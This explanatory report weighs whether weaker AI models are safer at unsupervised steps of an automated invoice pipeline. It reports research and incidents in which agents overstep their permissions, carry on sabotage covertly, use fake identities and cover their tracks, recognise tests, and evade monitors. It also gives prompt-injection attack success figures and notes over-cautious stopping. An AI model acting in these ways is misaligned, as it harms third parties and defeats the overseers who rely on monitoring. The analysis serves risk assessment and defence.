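Loose permissions can be a reason to avoid weak models. In Yang and colleagues' test, Qwen3-8B overreached in 64.9% of tasks and Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, in 55.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each did so in fewer than 10%. The stronger models could still overreach when narrower tools didn't work. GPT-5.2 chose an overpowered tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

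Larger models don't reliably overreach less. The large open model Qwen3.5-397B overreached in 27% to 40% of tasks, depending on the subject, while Gemini 3 Flash, from Google's cheaper range, overreached in 13% to 24%. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4-mini failed on 45.5% of requests when choosing skills, compared with 52.7% for the full GPT-5.4, but it overreached more often when choosing tools, at 58.8% compared with 43.8%. A company that can't remove the extra tools would have to test the models it is considering.

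It could also label the tools. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the 544 tasks on eight models after adding a note to each tool about how much power it carried. This reduced overreach by up to 19.3 percentage points, while a similar note about response times did not help. On most models, though, the notes mainly delayed the use of powerful tools until the narrow ones had failed. Even in the best result, which combined the notes with an instruction to use the least power necessary, the share of tasks completed without an overpowered tool rose only from 18.8% to 51.1%, so removing a tool is much more dependable than labelling it.

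A model can also do harm without exceeding its permissions. If a misaligned payment node overpaid a supplier by $500 a day, the company would lose $125,000 over 250 working days without any payment coming near a limit. A more capable model would probably be better at choosing amounts and suppliers that nobody would question, so a weaker one might do less of this kind of harm. But a weaker model is also likely to pay the wrong supplier by mistake more often.

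The clearest reason to worry about capability is that a stronger model may act in ways its designers didn't foresee. Clinton describes an agent that helps Anthropic's staff respond to security incidents and could read system logs, post in Slack and draft documents. In November 2025 Anthropic moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent found the cause before the person responsible had arrived. It then used Slack to ask another agent, which could write code, for a fix. It had never done this before, and nobody had planned for it.

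In this case the damage stayed limited because a person had to review the code before it went live. Clinton estimates that the worst result would have been a line from the logs appearing in a proposed code change. But the permission to post messages also let a model get code written, and Anthropic learned this only when a stronger model did it. If stronger models regularly find such routes, that is a reason to prefer weaker ones where nobody is watching.

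The invoice company could have the same gap if its investigating node can post in a channel where another agent takes requests to change supplier records. To find the gap, the company would have to list every person and agent that acts on the node's messages, because the node's permissions alone wouldn't reveal it. The company would also have to test those routes again whenever it upgrades the model.

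## The case for a weaker model where nobody is watching

A company can't be sure it has found every route around its permissions, but it can choose a model that is less likely to find one. Ozzie Gooen, main author of the Delegation Risk Framework, makes this a general rule, the principle of least intelligence, under which each component should have the least capability its task needs. He reasons that a component with little problem-solving ability can do only limited damage, even if it is misaligned.

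### Starting from fixed rules

The Delegation Risk Framework ranks the ways of building a component from least to most general. Fixed rules come first, then ordinary algorithms, then small models trained for one narrow task. Above those are general models constrained by detailed prompts and tests, then general models with few constraints, and finally systems that keep learning. The designer starts with rules and moves up a level only when the current one can't do the job. Gooen expects most components to stop at the first three levels. If a component seems to need a general model, he advises trying to split its task into simpler parts first.

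On this approach, the invoice company's paying node hardly needs a model. Once an invoice has a match, ordinary code can check the payee and the limit and send the money. Code won't split an $18,000 invoice to avoid a manager's review unless someone programs it to. But it would still pay a false invoice that the matching node had accepted.

The matching node could be part rule and part model. A rule can match an invoice that quotes an order number and agrees with that order on supplier, quantities and amount. If 600 of the month's 800 invoices are like that, the model judges only the other 200, and the clerk's five checks could cover 2.5% of its matches instead of 0.6%. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) recommends ordinary algorithms for predictable tasks because fewer calls to a model give attackers fewer openings.

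The reading node must handle hundreds of invoice layouts, so rules won't be enough, but a small model trained only on invoices might be. The investigating node reads contracts and old correspondence, and probably needs a general model. Gooen also suggests limiting the computing power and response time of general models, on the theory that planning a deception takes both.

All of this would make sense even if a person watched every step, because the principle bases a component's capability on its task. Gooen treats permissions and autonomy as separate limits. His code generator is highly capable because writing code takes creative problem-solving, while his unsupervised security checker needs only medium capability because its work is analytical. The checker also has wide access to live systems and detailed information about how they fit together. If supervision alone decided capability, the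 checker would have to be much weaker. His component for suggesting research hypotheses can be a general model with few constraints, because it can't act on its ideas and other components evaluate them.

Gooen says in *About This Site* that he produced the documentation in a few days with substantial help from Claude, and that nobody has validated its recommendations in working systems. The principle alone is therefore not enough to justify using weaker models at unwatched nodes.

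### The argument from inability

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview published in April, supplies the first step. For a model to cause harm through a misaligned action, it has to attempt the action and the attempt has to succeed:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

The chance that a model attempts something harmful depends on its alignment, and the chance that it succeeds depends on its ability, its permissions and whoever might stop it. Ability is easier to test than alignment, so operators may be more confident that a model couldn't do something harmful than that it wouldn't try.

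Suppose that, without review, a strong model would succeed at a certain harmful action in 50% of attempts and a weak model in 10%. A reviewer with a 70% catch rate cuts these figures to 15% and 3%. Removing the reviewer raises the strong model's chance of success by 35 percentage points and the weak model's by only 7. In this invented example, the weak model is less likely to succeed without review (10%) than the strong model is with it (15%), so a company can partly make up for a missing reviewer by choosing a weaker model. The gap between those two figures may be wider in practice, because a strong model might also be better at getting past the reviewer.

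A good record is also more convincing when a model is less able to hide bad aims. Anthropic argues that Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models could not have hidden consistent bad aims across so much use, so the absence of warning signs is evidence that they had no such aims. It gives this argument less weight for Mythos Preview, because the increase in capability was unusually large. Strong models may also recognise tests. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) notes that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. Its good behaviour in those tests is therefore weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

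Using a weaker model protects the company only from harms that take skill, such as those that require a long plan, a way around a restriction, or concealment. A weak model can still pay the wrong supplier, since that is no harder than paying the right one. Being bad at concealing fraud makes the model safer only if someone might eventually check the accounts, for example in an annual audit that might expose a clumsy fraud.

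In its assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic could no longer argue that the harmful tasks it worried about were too hard for the model. It thought the model might manage all of them with enough computing time, no monitoring and the chance to retry after failing. Anthropic relied instead on the model's limited ability to do them secretly and to get them right the first time. Neither limit would help at a node with no monitoring and unlimited attempts, so a company relying on a model's limits for safety there would need one that couldn't do the harmful tasks at all.

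A weaker model is also safer only if it doesn't attempt harm much more often. In the example above, where the two models succeed in 10% and 50% of unsupervised attempts, the weaker one is safer if it makes fewer than five times as many attempts. Less capable models can be less aligned. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub, a collection of model summaries, that Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 on most of eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including claiming to have finished a task that wasn't done. The summary doesn't suggest a difference close to fivefold, but it does mean a company can't assume the attempt rate will stay the same when it changes models.

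In its threat model for Mythos Preview, Anthropic would consider serious harm very unlikely if models couldn't reliably carry out complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing everything the models did. It considers the risk higher when models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. How much higher depends on how prone the models are to misbehave and how well the company monitors them.

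Capability and supervision both change between these two situations, so comparing them doesn't show how much a weak model helps when nobody reviews its work. The threat model also excludes honest mistakes, which weaker models usually make more often.

### Why the best-aligned model carried the greatest risk

Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date. It also said the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released (quoted in Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*). Both can be true, because a model can attempt harm less often and still be more dangerous when it does.

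In its April assessment, Anthropic judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be very low, but higher than for previous models, for three reasons. The model still sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles, its skill at software engineering and cybersecurity made it better at working around restrictions, and people used it more autonomously than any earlier model.

Anthropic illustrated this with a comparison to mountain guides. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice but may put clients in greater danger, because clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs and can follow them to more remote places. Suppose the novice makes a serious mistake on 2% of climbs and the seasoned guide on 1%, but a mistake on the harder climbs is five times as likely to kill someone. The seasoned guide's clients are then two and a half times as likely to die.

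Verma and Tkeshelashvili object that the comparison makes the risk look voluntary. A client can refuse a climb, but they think people affected by AI are more like passengers on a plane whose engine is the AI. In the invoice example, the company is like the client because it decides how much work to hand over, while its suppliers are like the passengers because they have no say in which model handles their bank details.

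The mountain comparison also suggests taking the seasoned guide up an easy mountain instead of hiring the novice. If the company upgrades a node's model but keeps its task, permissions and reviews the same, greater autonomy no longer adds to the risk. The remaining concern is that the new model is better at getting around restrictions, though its better alignment might outweigh that. Anthropic's comparison is therefore a warning against giving a strong model more freedom on the basis of good behavior, and a much weaker reason to put a less capable model in a node whose job stays the same.

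But better alignment on average doesn't guarantee better behaviour in every situation. Verma and Tkeshelashvili describe tests of Mythos Preview by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The model did not begin sabotage on its own, but when AISI placed it partway through sabotage, it continued at twice the rate of its predecessors, usually covertly. A node could face a similar situation if it took over a case file in which an earlier node had started to falsify a record.

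### A weaker model as a checker

AI control research studies how to safely use a strong model that might be working against its operators. One approach is to have a trusted model help check the strong model's work. A trusted model is one that operators judge unable or very unlikely to subvert them, often because it is weak.

Letting a weaker model work without close supervision would reverse the usual pipeline practice of having the best model check the others. The reason for doing so is that operators trust the weaker model because of what it can't do, not because they have watched it behave well.

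### The covert-task tests

Anthropic tests whether its models can carry out sabotage alongside their assigned work, such as adding a back door to a computer system, without an automated monitor catching them. In one such test, where the monitor could not see the model's reasoning, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 49%. Because the monitor was software, the test resembles a node with an automated check but no person watching.

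The eightfold difference is the most direct evidence that a weaker model can be safer at such a node, but inability explains only part of it. Anthropic attributes Haiku's low rate partly to the monitor, which caught most of its attempts, and partly to Haiku often declining to try. If Haiku had declined half the time, for example, it would have succeeded in 12% of its actual attempts. Declining is a matter of alignment, so another small model might decline less often.

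On a separate set of harmful computer tasks, Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6% and Opus 5.5 refused 79.5%, while Haiku's predecessor, Claude Haiku 4.5, refused 58.9%. In those tasks, people asked for harm, which is different from a model choosing it, but refusal rates still changed far more between the two generations of the small model than between the current small and large ones.

The advantage of a weaker model may also shrink when the monitor can read a node's reasoning. Haiku 5.5 and the more capable Sonnet 5.5 both almost never succeeded when the monitor could read their reasoning. With the reasoning hidden, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded less often than Opus 5.5 but more often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 5.

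### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Even for the strongest models, the case for low risk depends heavily on what they can't do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on several claims, the first being that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. One limitation the report lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. It also warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

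METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

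The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review, but METR states that Anthropic neither redacted it nor changed its conclusions.

If limited capability is the main protection, a company keeps more of that protection by choosing a weaker model. But METR was referring to protection against catastrophes, which would take great skill to cause. Overpaying a supplier by $500 a day takes much less skill, so a model too weak to cause a catastrophe could still be capable of cheating the invoice company.

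### The July 2026 incident at AISI

The clearest example of a strong model going far beyond its task with little supervision is a test at AISI in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the cybersecurity challenge required agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so the conditions were more permissive than in public products.

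In 10 of the runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations unconnected to the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

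The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the 28th. The team stopped every run within an hour, but it had found the problem through general security monitoring, because nobody had built a system to watch this test as it ran.

AISI's explanation of its own mistake supports the case for weaker models. It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. The same permissions and light supervision had become more dangerous because the models had improved. A weaker model that couldn't solve the challenge might simply have failed, since keeping up several false identities over a long task takes considerable skill.

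The counts fit that explanation but don't prove it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in 1 of 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs combined. At Mythos 5's rate, about nine of those 44 runs would have included unsanctioned actions. But the models differ in training as well as capability. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public site that later agents found and used.

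The test also pushed the agents towards misbehaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. AISI had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

AISI (2026) investigated Mythos 5's behaviour further, partly because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision. The resulting technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), describes simulated versions of the original test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem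 was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

Newer models behaved better in the follow-up tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or a greater awareness of being tested. If it was training, a company may be able to run a strong model at an unwatched node with less risk of misbehaviour, but if the newer models were only better at recognising tests, the improvement could disappear in ordinary work.

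### The limits of relying on weakness

After learning of this and other incidents in cybersecurity testing, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from very low to low. It rates the risk as low for both Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and notes that a less capable model can still pose this kind of risk. The rating covers catastrophic harm and is too coarse to show a modest difference between two models, but it doesn't support the idea that a small model is safe by default.

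The capability of a "small" model also changes each year. Haiku 5.5 is Anthropic's small model, but it roughly matched or beat Sonnet 5, from the larger Sonnet range, on four automated tests of abilities relevant to chemical and biological weapons. A company that always uses the newest small model at its unwatched nodes will therefore keep making those nodes more capable, perhaps without anyone deciding to. To rely on a node being too weak to cause harm, the company would have to list the harmful things the node must be unable to do and test each new model against that list. Staying with an old model would keep capability constant, but the company would miss alignment improvements such as the rise in refusals between Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5.

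A checker can also be too weak to understand what it is checking. Wibowo and Polyzos point out that less capable models write poor critiques and may fail to use feedback. They are discussing models that review their own work, but reviewing another model's work takes much the same skill. Suppose the investigating node reports that a contract allows a supplier to charge 4% more after a delay. A weak checker could confirm that the contract exists and contains the figure 4%, but miss that the clause applies only to delays caused by the company. Its approval would then be worse than no check if it led the clerk to read the finding less carefully.

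The case for a weaker model is hardest to apply to the investigating node. Clerks rarely see its searches, and a strong model that can send messages might find a route nobody planned for. But a model that can't follow a contract will write bad findings, and the correcting node will base its drafts on them. Gooen's advice to split a difficult task partly solves this. A weak model with read-only access could search the files and copy out the relevant passages, and a strong model with no tools could write the finding from those passages alone. The clerk, who reads every finding, would then see the strong model's work, and the weak model would do the unwatched searching. The clerk still couldn't easily tell when the weak model had missed a document.

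## How weaker models fail without supervision

A missed document is an honest error, and honest errors are the main reason not to put a weak model where nobody checks its work. Suppose the matching node judges 200 invoices a month, and a weak model gets 5% of them wrong while a strong one gets 1% wrong. If a clerk catches 70% of the mistakes, three wrong matches a month get through with the weak model and 0.6 with the strong one. Without the clerk, the figures are ten and two, so removing the clerk adds seven errors a month with the weak model and 1.4 with the strong one.

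Weaker models also tend to be less consistent. *LiveClawBench* (Long, Du et al., 2026) tested 17 agents three times on each of 134 assistant tasks, such as rearranging a disrupted trip. GPT-5.5 passed at least one of the three runs on 67.9% of tasks, and Qwen3.5-Plus did so on 59.7%. But GPT-5.5 passed all three runs on 53.7% of tasks, compared with only 22.4% for Qwen3.5-Plus. The two models might seem similar to a person who can reject a bad run and order another, but at a step no one supervises, the company has to accept whatever the model does the first time.

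### Capability as a limit on autonomy

The ExxonMobil framework applies this reasoning to whole systems. A system's capability rating, from C1 to C5, determines the maximum autonomy it may have, from A1 to A5.

| Capability | What the system can do | Highest autonomy | What people do at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C1** | Recognise patterns or reason simply when called | A1, "hands on" | Carry out the task, calling the system for single steps |
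| **C2** | Reason well enough to advise | A2, "instructions on" | Ask for advice, then decide and act themselves |
| **C3** | Plan, use tools and finish tasks that people define | A3, "eyes on" | Supervise a workflow whose actions they can approve, reverse or mitigate |
| **C4** | Plan from a goal and run open-ended workflows | A4, "mind on" | Set goals and limits beforehand, and handle exceptions |
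| **C5** | Run, monitor and adapt a whole operation | A5, "mind off" | Set policies |

The company then asks whether the risk is acceptable at that level of autonomy. If it isn't, the company lowers the level, and if even A1 is too risky, it redesigns the system. The paying node sends small, hard-to-recover payments that nobody approves, so it would sit at about A4 and need a C4 rating. Under Gooen's principle of least intelligence, the same node would run on a few lines of ordinary code.

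Zheng and colleagues describe two ExxonMobil systems that run with less autonomy than their capability would allow. In the first, which repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data, a supervising agent passes each request to subagents that detect gaps, read job logs and start repairs. The designers limit each subagent's reasoning to three or four steps because language models become less reliable over longer chains. The system rates C4, but ExxonMobil runs it at A3, with a person approving consequential actions, because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt data that other systems use. The second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It rates C3 but only gives advice (A2), because its conclusions are hard to check against known answers and a wrong equipment choice is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

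Under the framework, a less capable system may also have more freedom than a highly capable one if its scope is tightly constrained. For example, a C3 system that sorts help-desk tickets could run at A3 while a C4 system that orders drilling equipment stays at A2. However, the capability rating still limits how much freedom a system can have. On a strict reading, a small model that only extracts figures from invoices would rate C1, and a person would have to call it for every invoice. That seems too strict for a task with so few ways to go wrong, and a company could reasonably let such a model run unattended if later checks catch its mistakes.

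Zheng and colleagues give no failure rates, so the framework reflects one company's judgement that weaker models need closer supervision. Evidence for that judgement has to come from testing the models.

### Resistance to prompt injection

Claude Haiku 5.5 looked safer than Opus 5.5 in the covert-task test, but an attacker can more easily turn it against its user. Anthropic measures this with a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which gives an attacker up to 15 attempts to make hidden instructions work. The attacker succeeded 83.2% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 7.1% against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against Opus 5.5.

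These are not the chances that a single malicious email succeeds. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If attempts are independent, a 7.1% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts means about 0.5% per attempt for Haiku 5.5, and 1.0% means about 0.07% for Opus 5.5. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn and some situations are easier to exploit than others, but the formula shows why supervision matters. A clerk who notices a strange invoice can block the supplier. If nobody reads the invoices, the supplier can keep sending them, and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds would be 39% against Haiku 5.5 and 6% against Opus 5.5.

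*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave a final reply that hid it, so a reviewer who reads only the final reply would miss the attack.

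Within the Claude 4.5 family, more capable models resisted attacks better. Attacks succeeded in 1.3% of attempts against Haiku, 1.0% against Sonnet and 0.5% against Opus. Only Haiku had reasoning switched on, which may have helped it. The attackers could see the whole conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that a dishonest supplier would lack.

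Success rates depend heavily on which attacks are used. At 1.3% per attempt, the formula gives an attacker an 18% chance of beating Haiku 4.5 within 15 attempts, far below the 83.2% in Anthropic's test. The competition counted every participant's failed attempts, whereas a benchmark may use only strong attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of attacks that had already worked on at least one model, the success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 0.5% to 2.5%. *AutoPI* (2026), an independent paper, reports that the standard attacks in AgentDojo, an older public benchmark, succeeded in 4.1% of scenarios against Haiku 5.5 and 10.4% against the open model Qwen3.6-35B.

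A model's vulnerability to attack also depends on how it receives content. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Haiku 5.5 in 0.2% of coding scenarios, 4.0% of scenarios with ordinary tools and 24.4% of scenarios where it worked by viewing a screen and clicking. If the investigating node has to look up deliveries on a supplier's website, the company should connect it through a data feed where one exists. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) compared attacks hidden in a tool's output with the same attacks in the tool's description. Changing the location reversed which model was more resistant in 44.9% of model pairs. A company's test results may therefore not show which model is safer unless the test uses the same route as its pipeline.

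Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards in its products, which can make up for some of a model's weakness. VentureBeat reports that in coding tasks, safeguards cut an automated attacker's success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09% of single attempts. That reduction is about threefold, smaller than the sevenfold difference between Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5.

Stronger models could plausibly be easier to attack. *Silent Egress* (2026) points out that they follow instructions more faithfully and use tools more reliably, so they may also be better at carrying out an attacker's instructions. Its experiments used only a small model, but a result in *INFUSE* (2026) is consistent with this argument. Attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5 and 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

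A model can also have a low attack success rate because it fails at every task, including the injected one. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found that some models handled raw web pages badly and often produced no usable output, which made them look resistant. When the models received the page as plain text, which is easier to process, small models followed the hidden instructions 8.0% of the time, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for other model classes. The reading node would probably get plain text from a PDF invoice.

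A model that resists only some hidden instructions offers little protection at a pipeline step where attackers can keep trying. In *RIPA* (2026), a test of robot controllers, Llama-3.3-70B obeyed every hidden instruction, while two models about a tenth of its size ignored direct orders to override their instructions. But both small models always obeyed when the attacker put the order on a new line or disguised it with formatting.

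### Refusals and alignment

Resisting hidden instructions is different from refusing an openly harmful request, and on refusals the larger models have no clear advantage.

| Model | Harmful computer tasks refused | Harmful coding requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 58.9% | 66.6% |
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | 82.6% | 84.3% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5.5** | 79.5% | 85.2% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 79.5% | 81.0% |
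| **Claude Mythos 5.1** | 87.5% | 88.5% |

Mythos 5.1, a more restricted model for cybersecurity and life-science work, refused the most in both tests, but Opus 5.5 refused no more than the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 and less than Haiku 5.5. In the computer test, Haiku 5.5 refused only three or four more of the 112 tasks than Opus 5.5 did. Haiku 5.5 also helped with 98.9% of sensitive but permitted security requests, up from 88.7% for Haiku 4.5, so its advantage over Haiku 4.5 did not come from refusing everything.

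These rates matter for an unwatched node mostly when a user or another agent sends it a harmful request. The evidence on broader measures of alignment is mixed, so a company can't infer a model's alignment from its price. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model improved on Sonnet 4.6 but fell short of recent models in the more capable Opus and Mythos classes. But Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, from October 2025, reports that the small model compared favourably on many measures with the larger Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5.

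### Unsafe behaviour during ordinary work

Several 2026 benchmarks test whether agents stay within safe limits while doing a job. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu et al., 2026) tested 13 agents on 570 tasks with simulated tools. In some tasks, an honest user gave vague or incomplete instructions, and in others, a hostile user tried to steer the agent into harm. A run counted as safe only if every step met the criteria for that task. Another model scored the runs and matched 96% of the labels on which two human reviewers had agreed.

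The more capable models acted safely more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted safely in 79% of runs and GPT-5.1 in 68%, while the four small or older open models from Meta and Alibaba did so in only 3% to 6%. The scoring left out runs that failed for technical reasons before anything unsafe happened, so these failures did not lower the weaker models' scores.

Even strong models did badly when they had to notice that an instruction was incomplete. One task asked the agent to book theatre tickets for "the product leads" without naming them, using a vaguely described company login. On such tasks, agents behaved safely in only 7.35% of runs on average. The rate was 5.88% for Sonnet 4.5 and 26.47% for GPT-5.1, the best model. The others mostly guessed instead of asking. The consultant's invoice with no order number has the same problem, so a better model alone may not fix it. The company could write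 a rule that sends every such invoice to a clerk.

Longer instructions do little to make up for a weaker model. When Chen and colleagues added descriptions of common attacks to the prompt, some stronger models became better at recognising the attacks, but weaker models improved little.

LiveClawBench complicates the picture. Twelve of its tasks test safety, for example by asking an agent to tell fellow travellers about a flight change without revealing the medical and legal appointments in the user's calendar. The score starts with how much of the task the agent completed and subtracts points for harm:

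safety score = max(0, completion − deductions)

Kimi-K2.7-Code had the best overall score on the benchmark, 76.0 out of 100, but scored 51.3 on the safety tasks. GLM-5.1 scored slightly lower overall, at 74.7, but had the best safety score, 59.5. With only 12 safety tasks, failing one completely would lower a model's safety score by about eight points, which is the gap between these two models, so the safety ranking is weak evidence.

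Long and colleagues found that capable agents often did too much. While combining information from several services and changing files, they leaked private details or altered things they should have left alone. Anthropic's incident-response agent did something similar when it used Slack to get code written. Agents with lower scores tended to make more "blind edits", changing files they had not read, though with only 17 models this could be chance. An investigating node could make either mistake, by copying a supplier's bank details into a widely shared file or by overwriting a case note it had never opened.

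*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents in 1,072 simulated work situations in which another model pressed them to cut corners. In one, an agent was processing a building permit whose summary listed every inspection as passed, while the records listed the fire inspection as pending. After three messages about deadlines, the agent marked the permit as final. The matching node faces much the same choice when an invoice note lists the goods as received and the warehouse record doesn't.

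On average, agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of episodes, but the rate varied widely between models. It was below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and above 80% for Llama-3.3-70B. Jia and colleagues also measured how much work the agents got done, using a smaller set of 224 episodes per model.

| Model | Unsafe episodes | Task fully or partly completed | Stopped although a safe option existed |
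|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 0.9% | 53.6% | 17.0% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 3.6% | 52.2% | 25.9% |
| **GLM-5.1** | 16.1% | 62.5% | 8.9% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 65.6% | 31.7% | 7.6% |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 92.9% | 16.5% | 1.8% |

Across the 12 models, the safer ones also completed more work. But Haiku 4.5's caution also made it stop in a quarter of episodes when it could have continued safely. A person supervising the node could tell it to carry on. At an unsupervised node, an invoice may sit unpaid until the supplier complains, which is usually better than a wrong payment but still a failure.

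Haiku 4.5 also shows how widely one model's scores can vary. It was among the safest models under pressure from a user, but in Anthropic's test, attackers could nearly always get past it with hidden instructions. It might have been a good choice for a node that handles staff requests but a terrible one for reading email from strangers.

The scores in this benchmark are less certain than the large number of episodes suggests. Human reviewers agreed with the main automated judge on only 78% of labels. Most episodes also lasted no more than four exchanges, and an unattended node may run for much longer than ten. When Jia and colleagues allowed ten exchanges in 180 of the situations, the unsafe share rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. Among those designed to test long tasks, it rose from 62.9% to 80.0%.

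### Size, generation and training

"Weaker" can mean smaller, older or less thoroughly trained for safety, and developers also train their models differently. Most comparisons vary several of these factors at once. For example, Llama-3.3-70B is larger than many safer models, but it dates from 2024 and comes from a different developer. The comparisons below vary fewer of them.

| Models | Main difference | Measure | Result |
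|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1: 8B and 70B** | Size | Safe runs, Chen and colleagues | 3.3% and 4.7% |
| **Qwen3: 8B and 32B** | Size | Safe runs, Chen and colleagues | 5.2% and 6.1% |
| **Claude 4.5: Haiku, Sonnet and Opus** | Product tier | Successful injections per attempt, Dziemian and colleagues | 1.3%, 1.0% and 0.5% |
| **Qwen3.5-Flash and Qwen3.6-Flash** | Generation | Average task score, Long and colleagues | 54.0 and 70.2 |
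| **Claude Sonnet: 3.5, 4 and 4.5** | Generation | Safe runs, Chen and colleagues | 35%, 55% and 79% |
| **Claude Haiku: 4.5 and 5.5** | Generation | Injection within 15 attempts, Anthropic | 83.2% and 7.1% |

The Llama and Qwen3 pairs come closest to isolating the effect of size, because the models in each pair share a developer and a generation. Size made almost no difference to their safety. But all four models did so badly that a difference would have been hard to see, so the result may not hold for models with better safety training. The Claude tiers are a less exact test of size, since Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are product names and Anthropic may train them differently.

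Model generation made a much bigger difference. The two Qwen Flash models have the same number of parameters, the adjustable values a model learns, yet the newer one scored 16 points higher. It also beat the far larger Qwen3.5-Plus, which scored 57.0. The same pattern appears in resistance to prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers given up to 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. If the small Haiku 5.5 took the same test, its 7.1% rate is close to that of Opus 4.8, a larger model from earlier in the year.

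*Where You Inject Matters* (2026) also found that a model's generation affected attack success more than its tier did. A fixed attack on coding agents succeeded 12.2% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 0.6% against GPT-5.6. It never succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. In office workflows, it succeeded slightly more often against Opus (2.6%) than against Sonnet (1.6%).

A new generation of models is usually both more capable and trained differently for safety, so these comparisons can't separate the two effects. Anthropic's tests of agents that use a screen suggest that training matters a good deal. An automated attacker made 2,800 attempts on each model. It succeeded 2.50% of the time against Fable 5, which was among Anthropic's most capable models, 2.25% against the less capable Sonnet 5, and only twice (0.07%) against Fable 5.1. Capability alone doesn't explain why Fable 5 did no better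 than Sonnet 5. Yang and colleagues' experiment gives cleaner evidence of the effect of training, because retraining the same small model more than halved its use of overpowered tools.

The developer also accounts for some of the variation. In the injection competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of scientific knowledge, but 8.5% of attacks succeeded against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, capability was only weakly related to resistance, and the relationship could have been due to chance.

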